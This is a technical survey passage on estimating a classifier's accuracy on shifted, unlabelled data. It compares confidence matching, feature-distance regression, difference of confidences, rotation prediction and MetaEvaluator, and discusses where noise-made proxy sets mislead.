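On Office-Home, matching was slightly worse than no correction. In four of the twelve pairs, its error was identical to that of ordinary temperature scaling, as happens when the clean set is the nearest. In one of these pairs, with art as the original source and clip art as the new one, the calibration error was 28.1%. The network was evidently about as confident on clip art as on art, so its mean confidence did not indicate a shift.

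The training method may be part of the reason. The Office-Home and VisDA networks had trained on labelled images from the original source and unlabelled images from the new one. This technique, domain adaptation, can raise accuracy on the new source but often worsens calibration, so matching by confidence warrants extra caution when a classifier has been adapted this way.

### From calibration error to accuracy error

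ECE can differ from the error in an accuracy estimate based on mean confidence, because ECE adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy regardless of direction, while gaps in opposite directions cancel in an overall average. Suppose 600 predictions have average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and another 400 have average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.75. The ECE is 0.05, but the overall mean confidence is 0.85 and the overall accuracy is 0.84, so the estimate is off by only 0.01.

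The error of such an estimate is at most the ECE, so for ImageNet-Sketch, the mean confidence after matching was within 10.7 points of the true accuracy. It may have been much closer, but Salvador and colleagues report only calibration errors, which don't show the actual gap. They also didn't test using the matched set's accuracy as the estimate, which is the method in the worked example.

They found that a random sample of 100 deployment images was enough to choose a set, with about the same calibration error as the full data. Estimating accuracy by interpolation needs more images. If the confidences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the mean confidence of 100 images has a margin of error of ±0.05. Between severities 2 and 3 of the ladder, accuracy changes 1.7 times as fast as confidence, so the margin on the estimated accuracy is ±0.08. With 1,000 images, that margin falls to ±0.03. These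 margins don't include uncertainty in the ladder or any error from a failure of the shared assumption.

### Regressing accuracy on image features

Mean confidence reduces a dataset to one number. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2021) instead used features from inside the network and treated each proxy set as one training example for a regression.

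1. Start with labelled images from the same source as the training data that the classifier has not trained on.
2. For each proxy set, cut out the objects and place them on random patches of an unrelated photograph.
3. Apply three of six transformations, chosen at random: contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation.
4. Run the classifier, and record its accuracy and the statistics of its features, which are the activations in the layer before the output.
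5. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the statistics.

Replacing backgrounds imitates a kind of change that noise can't, which matters a great deal for camera traps, but it requires the outline of every object. Deng and Zheng got outlines from COCO, a collection of annotated photographs. Handwritten digits were easy to separate from their backgrounds because the original images were black and white.

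Their main statistic was the Fréchet distance between the features of the training data and those of the new set:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature vectors, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean falls from 2.0 to 1.4 and the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.7, the distance is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. Across the synthetic sets, the rank correlation between this distance and accuracy was about −0.91, so sets with a greater distance usually had lower accuracy.

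Deng and Zheng compared a linear regressor, which used only the Fréchet distance, with a small neural network, which also used the average of every feature and a compressed version of the covariance matrix. They trained the regressors on 3,000 synthetic sets for a digit classifier and 1,000 for one that sorted photographs into 12 classes, and tested them on five real datasets.

| Test set | True accuracy | Linear estimate | Neural network estimate |
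|---|---|---|---|
| USPS (scanned digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| SVHN (digits in street photographs) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The linear regressor had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 9.9 points on digits and 8.6 on photographs, and the neural network had an RMSE of 1.5 points on digits and 3.0 on photographs. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives more weight to large errors than mean absolute error (MAE) does.

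The linear regressor relies on a single distance, which led it to underestimate accuracy on Caltech by 13.6 points. Caltech images are far from the training photographs because they have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, but these features also make them easy to classify. The neural network used more information about the images and was off by 4.0 points.

Deng and Zheng then altered the three photograph datasets with transformations that were not in the synthetic sets. Across the nine original and altered sets, the neural network's largest error was 5.8 points and the linear regressor's was 13.6. The neural network was more accurate on seven of the nine.

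A much simpler rule, counting every prediction with confidence above 0.8 as correct, beat both regressors on photographs, with an RMSE of 2.3 points. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the RMSE to 7.0, and on digits it was above 20 for both thresholds. A fixed threshold can work well, but a practitioner without labels can't tell in advance which one will.

The linear regressor worked with as few as 50 synthetic sets because it has only two parameters to fit. The neural network needed many more sets and more images in each.

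Deng and Zheng state that their approach assumes the transformations can approximate the real variation. If the deployment data contain entirely different classes, the regressor still returns an estimate, but it is wrong. They suggest using an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to reject such cases.

### Regressing the accuracy drop on the confidence drop

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, returned to confidence, but used its change instead of its level. A classifier that is overconfident on ordinary data is often overconfident on shifted data too, and subtracting one mean confidence from the other removes the part of the error that they share. The method, difference of confidences, has two versions. The simple one assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence:

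estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean validation confidence − mean deployment confidence)

The other version fits a linear regression on synthetic sets to learn how much accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence. If the deployment data lack some of the classes, both means should cover only the classes the two datasets share.

On the ladder, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.75, a drop of 0.20. The simple version gives 0.92 − 0.20 = 0.72. A least-squares line through the five sets has a slope of 1.82, meaning that accuracy falls by 1.82 points for each point of confidence, and gives an estimate of 0.59. The same measurements thus lead to five different estimates:

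| Method | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean confidence, uncorrected | 0.75 |
| Difference of confidences, simple version | 0.72 |
| Interpolation between neighbouring severities | 0.64 |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 0.59 |
| Nearest set | 0.55 |

Interpolation and regression differ here because accuracy across the series of synthetic sets falls slowly at first and then faster, so a fitted straight line is too low in the middle. Plotting the points before fitting shows whether they bend this way. If they do, a curve or interpolation fits better. A straight line is safer when there are many types of corruption and the points scatter widely.

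Guillory and colleagues tested about a dozen ImageNet classifiers. They fitted the regressions on artificial corruptions, then estimated accuracy on six sets with natural shifts, including new photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. They also tested on types of artificial corruption left out of the fitting. The table gives MAE in percentage points.

| Method | Natural shifts | New artificial corruptions |
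|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, unchanged | 23 | 33 |
| Mean confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Difference of confidences, simple version | 7.2 | – |
| Difference of confidences, with regression | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Fréchet distance, with regression | Above 9.2 | 3.9 |

The Fréchet distance worked as well as the difference of confidences on artificial corruptions, but on natural shifts it was worse than using mean confidence with no regression. Guillory and colleagues had put similar corruptions in the same group, so that fitting on one blur could not make accuracy on another blur in the test data easier to predict. Testing an estimator on held-out corruptions is therefore not enough to show that it will work on real data, even if the corruptions are of new types.

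These results seem to conflict with the success of Deng and Zheng, who also relied on the Fréchet distance, but the experiments differed. Guillory and colleagues gave each regression a single number, so they did not test the richer features that made Deng and Zheng's neural network accurate. Deng and Zheng's synthetic sets also had new backgrounds, unlike those of Guillory and colleagues. The three photograph datasets in Deng and Zheng's test were only mildly shifted, with true accuracies between 86% and 93%.

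The error averaged 5.0 points but varied widely. It was greatest on sketches and renditions, although the difference of confidences roughly halved the error of mean confidence there. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the MAE was 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for mean confidence. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced the error to 29.3, still far too large to use. Labelled data from another real source are worth adding to the synthetic sets when available, but they don't make the method reliable under every shift.

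The method also did poorly for classifiers trained on artificial corruptions. It was no better than mean confidence for a classifier trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. Corruptions affect these networks less than others, so the relation between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images may not carry over to natural shifts. This is another reason to leave corruptions used in training out of the proxy sets. Even on artificial corruptions, mean confidence alone gave better estimates for two of the eight tested, both kinds of blur.

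### When only part of the deployment data is shifted

All these methods estimate accuracy on the deployment data as a whole, so they do not need a separate shift rate. But a proxy set normally has the same severity of shift throughout, while deployment data may mix ordinary and severely shifted images. Such a mixture can have the same mean confidence as a uniformly noisy set but a different accuracy.

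Suppose half of the deployment images resemble the clean set and half resemble severity 4. The mean confidence is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.765, and the true accuracy is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.58. Interpolating on the ladder at 0.765 gives an estimated accuracy of 0.66, which is 0.08 too high. The error arises because accuracy doesn't fall in a straight line as confidence falls. If it did, mixtures would lie on the same line and interpolation would be exact.

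An estimated shift rate helps to separate the mean confidence on shifted images from that on ordinary ones. If the rate estimated with an OOD detector, after correction for the detector's errors, is 0.5, the mean confidence on the shifted half must be (0.765 − 0.5 × 0.95)/0.5 = 0.58. That matches severity 4, and combining the accuracies of the two halves gives the correct overall accuracy, which is also 0.58. This assumes that the ordinary images have the same mean confidence in deployment as in validation.

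The result is fairly robust if the estimated rate is somewhat too high. For example, a rate of 0.55 gives an estimate of 0.59. But a rate of 0.45 implies a confidence of 0.54 on the shifted part, which is lower than on any set in the ladder, so interpolation is not possible. In that case, it is better to add a set with a higher severity or reconsider the rate than to extend the curve.

The synthetic sets can also include mixtures, such as clean and noisy images combined in proportions of 90:10, 70:30 and 50:50. A regression fitted to both mixed and uniform sets can use the spread of the network's confidences as well as their mean. The 50:50 mixture has many high and many low confidences, while a uniformly noisy set may have more in the middle.

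### Rotation as a test with free labels

Deployment images lack class labels, but one can create labels for a different task without human annotation. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, added a second output layer to a classifier and trained the network to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. After deployment, one rotates each new image by all four angles and measures how often the network predicts the correct angle.

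They then measured rotation accuracy and class accuracy on 500 synthetic sets for each of two tasks and 1,000 for a third. The correlation between the two was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on photographs in 12 classes. A linear regression that predicted class accuracy from rotation accuracy had an RMSE of 2.7 points on the real Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet photographs, and 8.9 on the two sets of digits. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, it predicted 91.9%, but the true accuracy was 88.2%. The regression became stable with about 200 synthetic sets.

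Deng, Gould and Zheng suggest that classification and rotation-prediction accuracy fall together because both tasks use the same internal features, which become less suitable as the data shift. Adding the rotation task had almost no effect on classification accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the network must be trained with the extra output from the start, so the method cannot be used on a classifier that is already fixed. Guillory and colleagues instead left the features unchanged and trained only a rotation predictor on top of them, which takes less computation. On new artificial corruptions, this was the only method worse than mean confidence, with an MAE of 9.3 points.

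Rotation is also meaningless for some subjects. A ball looks the same from every side, and an aeroplane photographed from below may have no obvious right way up. Many microscope and satellite images have the same problem.

### Scoring images one at a time

A regression over whole datasets gets only one training example from each synthetic set. In *Scoring Your Prediction on Unseen Data*, Chen, Zhang and Song instead trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that the classifier is right about each image. They estimated accuracy by averaging these probabilities over the deployment images. Their method won a challenge on estimating accuracy without labels at CVPR 2023, a computer vision conference.

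The small network received six numbers for each image:

- the entropy of the class probabilities;
- whether the confidence exceeds a threshold;
- the Fréchet distance of the whole dataset, which is the same for all of its images;
- the variance of the pixel values;
- the entropy of the pixel values;
- a measure of sharpness based on how strongly edges stand out.

Training data came from 1,000 transformed copies of the CIFAR-10 test set. The next table gives the RMSE, in percentage points, for two classifiers on 40 validation sets, which included corrupted and newly collected images.

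| Method | ResNet-56 | RepVGG-A0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation accuracy | 7.1 | 13.4 |
| Mean confidence, with regression | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Fréchet distance, with regression | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Six numbers per image | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The three measures of image quality had inconsistent effects. Adding them reduced the error from 5.8 to 3.7 points for RepVGG-A0 but raised it from 2.9 to 3.2 for ResNet-56. They may help when a classifier's prediction on a blurry image is correct but uncertain, and how often this happens depends on the classifier.

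On the challenge's 100 hidden test sets, the winning combination of two small networks had an RMSE of 6.4 points, nearly double the error on the validation sets. The hidden-set error is a better estimate of performance on a new task because the team could not adjust the method to those sets. But it was measured on small images in ten classes, with 1,000 synthetic sets for training, so errors could easily be larger on a harder task.

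### Tables and data errors

For tabular data, the synthetic sets simulate faults in the data pipeline instead of noise and blur. Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*, proposed that a subject expert specify which changes are likely. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann (2020), in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*, developed the idea into a system that raises an alarm when estimated performance drops. The system treats the classifier as a black box, using only its outputs, so it can also monitor a model that another company runs.

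For a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, the procedure could run as follows.

1. List the likely faults, such as missing, swapped or rescaled values.
2. Write a program that applies a random choice of these faults to a random share of the labelled records, and use it to make several hundred altered tables.
3. Run the model on each table. Record its true accuracy and some percentiles of its predicted probabilities, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th.
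4. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from the percentiles.
5. Compute the same percentiles for each unlabelled batch, and raise an alarm if the predicted accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

Redyuk and colleagues used percentiles as the input to their regression, and these contain more information than a mean. For example, if a fault pushes the predicted probabilities for a tenth of the records close to 0.5, the model's mean confidence may hardly change, but the lower percentiles will fall.

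Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann found that the predictor was reliable in most cases, across several datasets, models and types of error. It also outperformed several baselines on data with errors that nobody had specified, which is encouraging because no list of faults is complete. But a predictor fitted only to faults has no examples of a change in the patients, and such a change might not leave the traces in the outputs that faults often do.

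### One estimator for many classifiers

Each of these regressions applies to only one classifier. Anyone who retrains or replaces the classifier has to run the new version on all the synthetic sets and fit the regression again. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaEvaluator, which shares most of this work between classifiers.

MetaEvaluator is a small neural network with two inputs. The first is a set of three distances between the classifier's features on its training data and on the new data: the Fréchet distance, a distance that emphasises rare examples, and a distance that responds to changes in particular directions. The second is the context vector, a list of 512 numbers that describes the classifier. Training alternates between adjusting the context vector of each classifier in a reference pool and adjusting the shared network.

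To evaluate a new classifier, MetaEvaluator keeps its shared network fixed and fits only a new context vector, in three adjustment steps. The fitting uses the classifier's accuracy on labelled synthetic sets, so only the deployment data are unlabelled. Preparing the data and training MetaEvaluator took about three hours, and each new classifier then took one or two minutes. Two of the older methods took about three hours per classifier.

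A diffusion model, a type of image generator, made the synthetic images by editing the lighting, materials, camera, background or context (such as the weather) of real photographs. A mild shift used one of these five kinds of edit, a moderate shift two or three, and a strong shift at least three, including materials and either background or context. A separate model checked that each image still matched its label. The researchers drew sets of 10,000 from the resulting 2.5 million or so images. They estimated that this collection and a larger one for database queries cost less than $1,000 in total.

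The main image test used five classifiers that were not in the reference pool:

| Method | MAE in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Difference of confidences | 16.6 |
| Deng and Zheng's regression | 11.8 |
| Average accuracy on the most similar labelled sets | 9.7 |
| MetaEvaluator | 3.8 |

A version of the matching approach that looks up the most similar sets beat Deng and Zheng's regression but was far less accurate than MetaEvaluator. All the compared methods that learn from synthetic sets depend on the same assumption, so they differ in accuracy because of how much information they use and how they fit it. MetaEvaluator also worked outside image classification, with an MAE of 3.7 points for models that translate questions into database queries and 4.7 points for large language models on the same task when only their text output was available.

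The difference of confidences had an error of 16.6 points, more than three times the 5.0 that Guillory and colleagues reported on natural ImageNet shifts. Both figures can be right, because the classifiers, datasets and synthetic sets all differed. But the gap means that an error published for one benchmark is a poor predictor of the error on another, and the same caution applies to MetaEvaluator's 3.8.

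Pham and colleagues also measured how the MAE grows when the reference data are less relevant. The MAE was 3.1 points when the reference pool covered at least three quarters of the network architectures in the test, and 7.5 when the pool covered less than a quarter. It rose from 3.1 to 5.2 when the coverage of the synthetic data was reduced to half or less, and to 6.8 when the coverage was reduced to a quarter or less.

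MetaEvaluator is most useful to an organisation that evaluates many classifiers for similar tasks. A team with a single classifier would first have to assemble a reference pool, and would find a regression on its own synthetic sets simpler to build and check. Either way, the variety of the synthetic sets probably matters more than their number. For example, a team that expects new backgrounds gains more from one group of sets with replaced backgrounds than from another hundred levels of noise.

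## Where noise-made sets mislead

The accuracy of an estimate from noisy copies depends on how closely the classifier's response to noise matches its response to real shifted data. In tests on labeled datasets, artificial corruption was a fair guide to the effects of many changes in image quality, but a poor guide to the effects of changes in what the images show.

### Tests on recent models

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The researchers scored each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, which contains real photographs of similar scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.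 They computed the correlation between the two scores across models.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, is 75% for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for brightness. Artificial frost tracked real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name can mislead. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so its weak relation to night scenes is expected.

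A high correlation across models between scores on artificial and real corruptions helps in choosing between models, but the scores themselves can still differ. Suppose three models score 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 on artificial snow and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 on real snow. The correlation is perfect, yet every score on artificial snow is 0.15 too high. Agnihotri and colleagues endorse synthetic corruptions for relative comparisons, but an accuracy estimate also has to be close to the actual value.

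In a test of language models, artificial errors lowered accuracy less than human ones did. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, gave six open models mathematics questions with random punctuation marks added, equal to 10%, 30% or 50% of the question's length. In another version, they replaced words with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The misspellings lowered accuracy by about 8% on average, more than the heaviest punctuation did. A developer who made validation sets with these three levels of punctuation would have had none that lowered accuracy as much as the misspellings.

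The researchers also had each model answer every question up to 25 times and took the most common answer. The lightest punctuation noise made almost no difference for most model families with five answers, but misspellings typically still turned more than a tenth of the originally correct answers into wrong ones even with 25. Testing with punctuation alone would therefore have made voting look like a better safeguard than it is. The misspellings were real, but the researchers inserted them, so ordinary typing may cause a smaller or larger loss of accuracy.

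*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) reports a test of image classifiers that bears directly on matching by confidence. The networks had to recognise broad classes from subtypes absent from training, such as dogs of unfamiliar breeds. For each dataset, the researchers measured how far accuracy fell on these subtypes. They then interpolated along the severity levels of each ImageNet-C corruption to find the point where accuracy fell by the same amount, and compared the drops in confidence. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, confidence fell by 17.3 points on average under corruption but by only 9.9 points on the unseen subtypes.

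A ladder made from those corruptions would therefore underestimate the damage from new subtypes. If accuracy falls in proportion to confidence, a 9.9-point fall in confidence would give an estimate of 9.9/17.3 = 57% of the true loss, so a 30-point loss would be estimated as 17 points. A likely reason is that corruption weakens the visual features that confidence depends on, while a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar breed still has strong features, some of which point to the wrong class.

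### Noise and real data at equal confidence

Qadeer and colleagues made the most direct test of such matching in 2021. They measured a classifier's mean confidence on real shifted data, found the part of a noisy series with the same mean confidence, and compared the classifier's accuracy on the two. They generated the noisy series with their recipes for Gaussian noise, blending and random word replacement.

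| Classifier | Training data | Shifted data | Mean confidence | Real accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy with constant blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SNLI | MNLI | 0.792 | 0.509 | 0.520 | – |
| LSTM | Ten newsgroups | Ten other newsgroups | 0.868 | 0.168 | 0.410 | – |
| BERT | Ten newsgroups | Ten other newsgroups | 0.873 | 0.074 | 0.585 | – |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.863 | 0.113 | 0.247 | 0.474 |
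| DLA | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.845 | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.516 |

The LSTM and BERT are text networks, and ResNet-18 and DLA are image networks. Most of the rows are weak evidence about noise because of how the researchers paired the labels. At face value, noise gave a good estimate for SNLI but one that was 51 points too high for BERT.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and SVHN has ten classes of digits. The two share only the label numbers 0 to 9, so when a CIFAR-10 network classifies an SVHN image, its prediction counts as correct if the predicted class's number happens to equal the digit. Accuracy is therefore near 0.10 whatever the network has learned.

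The newsgroups, which are online discussion forums, have a similar problem. The researchers trained on every second group and gave each remaining group the label of its neighbour. In the dataset's usual order, baseball shares a label with motorcycles, not hockey. Classifying a baseball post as hockey is therefore a sensible choice that counts as an error. This may be why BERT's accuracy was 0.074, below the 0.10 expected from guessing.

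These rows are still relevant in one situation, when the deployment data contain none of the classes the classifier was trained on. A CIFAR-10 network can't make useful predictions about digits, yet the ResNet-18 had a mean confidence of 0.86 on SVHN. The noisy sets would have given an accuracy estimate of 0.25 or 0.47.

In two of the experiments, the labels keep their meaning. The first is SNLI to MNLI, where the task in both datasets is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The estimate was off by only 1.1 points, less than the 2.1-point difference between the two measurements of accuracy on unaltered SNLI data. But replacing words can make the original label wrong. Some recorded errors may have been correct for the altered sentences, so the close match could be partly luck.

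The second experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested on SVHN, which shows digits in street photographs. Its accuracy on SVHN was no better than guessing. Its confidence approached 100% as more noise was added to the images, and also as they were blended towards each of several constants. Average confidence on the altered images never fell to the level on SVHN, so no noisy set matched and the method gave no estimate. One success and one failure are too few to show how often adding noise works, but the failure shows that it can fail even when the labels mean the same thing in both datasets.

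### Robustness to artificial and natural shifts

A larger body of evidence comes from studies of robustness, which ask whether classifiers that withstand corruption also withstand natural shifts, meaning new photographs that nobody has altered. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Because a generally better classifier tends to score higher everywhere, they first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy:

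effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected from ordinary accuracy

The expected value comes from a curve fitted to standard classifiers. For example, if standard classifiers with an ordinary accuracy of 0.76 usually score 0.64 on shifted data, a classifier with the same ordinary accuracy that scores 0.66 has an effective robustness of 0.02.

Among classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the newly collected set of similar photographs. Effective robustness to attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool the network, had a correlation of −0.05 with it. No single artificial test consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts, although brightness and Gaussian blur did better than most on newly collected datasets.

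Accuracy on noise can still be related to accuracy on real data despite these low correlations, because Taori and colleagues had removed the part that ordinary accuracy predicts. For standard classifiers, ordinary accuracy alone predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy almost perfectly. The low correlations do suggest that if special training makes a network do unusually well on noisy copies, it may do no better than expected on new photographs. A noise-based estimate will then be too high.

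Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues defended artificial tests in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and found that every training method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Training on distorted images even helped with paintings and other renditions. Combining two such methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, reduced a ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R, a set of such renditions, from 63.9% to 53.2%.

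The same paper reports a shift for which distortions were almost useless. The researchers trained networks to identify types of business from photographs of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then changed one property at a time.

| Training method | Same source | Older camera | Photographs from 2017 | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise added | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% |
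| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

The error rate changed little with a different camera or an earlier year, but it roughly doubled in France, where buildings and shop designs look different. In a clothing test, changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of a garment was hidden reduced average precision, a measure of how well the network finds each garment, from 77.6 to 55.1. Training with speckle noise raised it only to 55.8.

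The two studies conflict less than they seem to. ImageNet-V2 consists of ordinary photographs with no particular degradation, while the blurry photographs have the defect that artificial blur imitates. Both studies also compare training methods. A method can reduce errors on both artificial and real blur even if the two error rates differ, so the favourable results are stronger evidence for using noise as a stress test than for using it to estimate accuracy.

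Deng and colleagues' 2023 work on confidence and dispersity supports estimation more directly. For each ImageNet network, they used 95 artificially corrupted sets to fit a line relating accuracy to a score that needs no labels, then checked whether six real sets fell on it. With a score that combines confidence and how evenly the predictions spread across classes, all six were close to the line, including sketches and ObjectNet, which contains everyday objects in varied scenes. Those two were far from the line with scores based on confidence alone.

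So corrupted images can be a useful guide to real images that look nothing like them, if the score measures more than confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports the same advantage for combined scores in further tests, including corruptions that imitate three-dimensional effects. But the six real sets did not include ImageNet-A, on which the method of Guillory and colleagues failed. The combined score also became unreliable when the rarest class was at most a fifth as common as the most common one.

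In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) looked for measures that predict which networks lose the most accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Measures that worked on ordinary test images did not reliably work on corrupted ones. They limit their conclusions to the corruptions they tested, "not distribution shift in general".

### What noise leaves unchanged

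Adding noise to a photograph of a deer changes its pixels but not the animal, the hillside behind it, the share of deer in the validation set or the definition of a deer. A change in any of these last four can make a classifier fail.

Suppose a network classifies 55% of images correctly from the animal and another 35% only because it recognises the hillside. Mild noise leaves both cues visible, so accuracy stays close to 90%. At a new site without the hillside, accuracy falls to 55% even if every picture is sharp. Strong noise could also lower accuracy to 55%, but the new pictures would give no reason to choose that severity. Holding out all images from one camera or replacing the backgrounds tests for this failure directly.

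*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) points out that corruption tests mainly stress perception in models that reason about images. They do not show whether a clearly visible but irrelevant object will mislead the model's reasoning.

Noisy copies also keep the class frequencies of the originals. Suppose noise reduces the share of deer that the earlier classifier recognises from 95% to 85%, and the share of foxes from 60% to 40%. On a validation set with 80% deer, accuracy with noise is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.76. At an equally noisy site with 40% deer, it is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.58. If the new site's class frequencies are available, weighting each species' accuracy on the noisy set by those frequencies corrects the estimate.

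No such correction exists for concept shift, because noisy copies carry the old labels.

Even some changes in image quality are hard to imitate digitally. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 existing images, taken with a real camera under varied lighting and sensor settings. The researchers found that the usual digital alterations did not cover the resulting shifts. A team that knows which camera it will use could make a smaller set the same way, since a photograph of a labelled picture keeps its label. Such a set would capture the effects of the camera and the light, but not of new places or subjects.

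### Equal severity, unequal difficulty

The choice of corruption can also make a noise-made set misleading. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) tested all 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions with conformal prediction, which gives each image a list of possible classes instead of a single one. They used clean images to set the threshold for including a class, so that the list would contain the correct class 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of lists that contain the correct class.

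| Corruption | Coverage at severity 3 | Coverage at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Pixelation | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Fog | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Impulse noise | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Shot noise | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Frosted glass blur | 0.28 | 0.14 |

At severity 5, coverage ranged from 0.75 for brightness to 0.05 for reduced contrast. JPEG compression at severity 5 did less harm than frosted glass blur at severity 3. Reduced contrast was the sixth mildest of the 15 corruptions at severity 3 but the most harmful at severity 5, where an image keeps about 5% of its original contrast.

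Coverage can differ from accuracy. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, 76% of the lists were empty, but the classifier's first choice could still have been right for some of those images. Still, coverage varies widely with the type of corruption. If 30% of the deployment images had a severity 5 corruption, overall coverage would be 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.85 for brightness and 0.65 for contrast.

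The three types of noise had almost the same coverage at severity 5. Trying all three therefore amounts to repeating one test, though a practitioner could mistake the agreement for confirmation. Using one corruption from each of the noise, blur, weather and digital families would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show the same unevenness. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models from four families with 49 types of image alteration. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the image, severe darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, while the mildest frosted glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the image upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest severity. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from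 resampling and warping the image. A resizing step in the software that prepares images for a model may therefore deserve more attention than sensor noise.

Saxena and colleagues also removed the images altogether, which is a useful check for any model that takes both text and images. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 40.2% on MMBench, but only from 31.5% to 24.4% on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions on academic subjects. A small drop under noise on MMMU-Pro therefore doesn't show that the model is robust to noisy images, because removing the images entirely lowers its accuracy by only 7 points.

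The choice of severity can change which classifier looks best. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of classifiers varied across seven levels of contrast, a variation that averaging over the levels hides. Classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar corruptions, such as blur and noise, may also differ greatly on new kinds of distortion. Li and colleagues found that the accuracies of nine networks pretrained on web images had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the artificial distortions of LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks for shifted data.

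### Warning signs

Several signs of trouble are visible without class labels for the deployment data.

- **Corruption families disagree at the same confidence.** Find the point in each family where mean confidence equals that of the deployment data, and compare the accuracies. For the DLA network of Qadeer and colleagues, Gaussian noise gave 0.106 and constant blending gave 0.516. With such a gap, confidence doesn't determine accuracy even on artificial data, and the whole range is a more honest result than its midpoint. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the families may miss the same change.

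- **Confidence stays level or rises as noise increases.** The MNIST network is the extreme case, but confidence can also fall at first and then recover, as it did for the DLA network. Two severities then have the same mean confidence and different accuracies, so matching cannot tell them apart. Plotting confidence all the way to pure noise reveals this.

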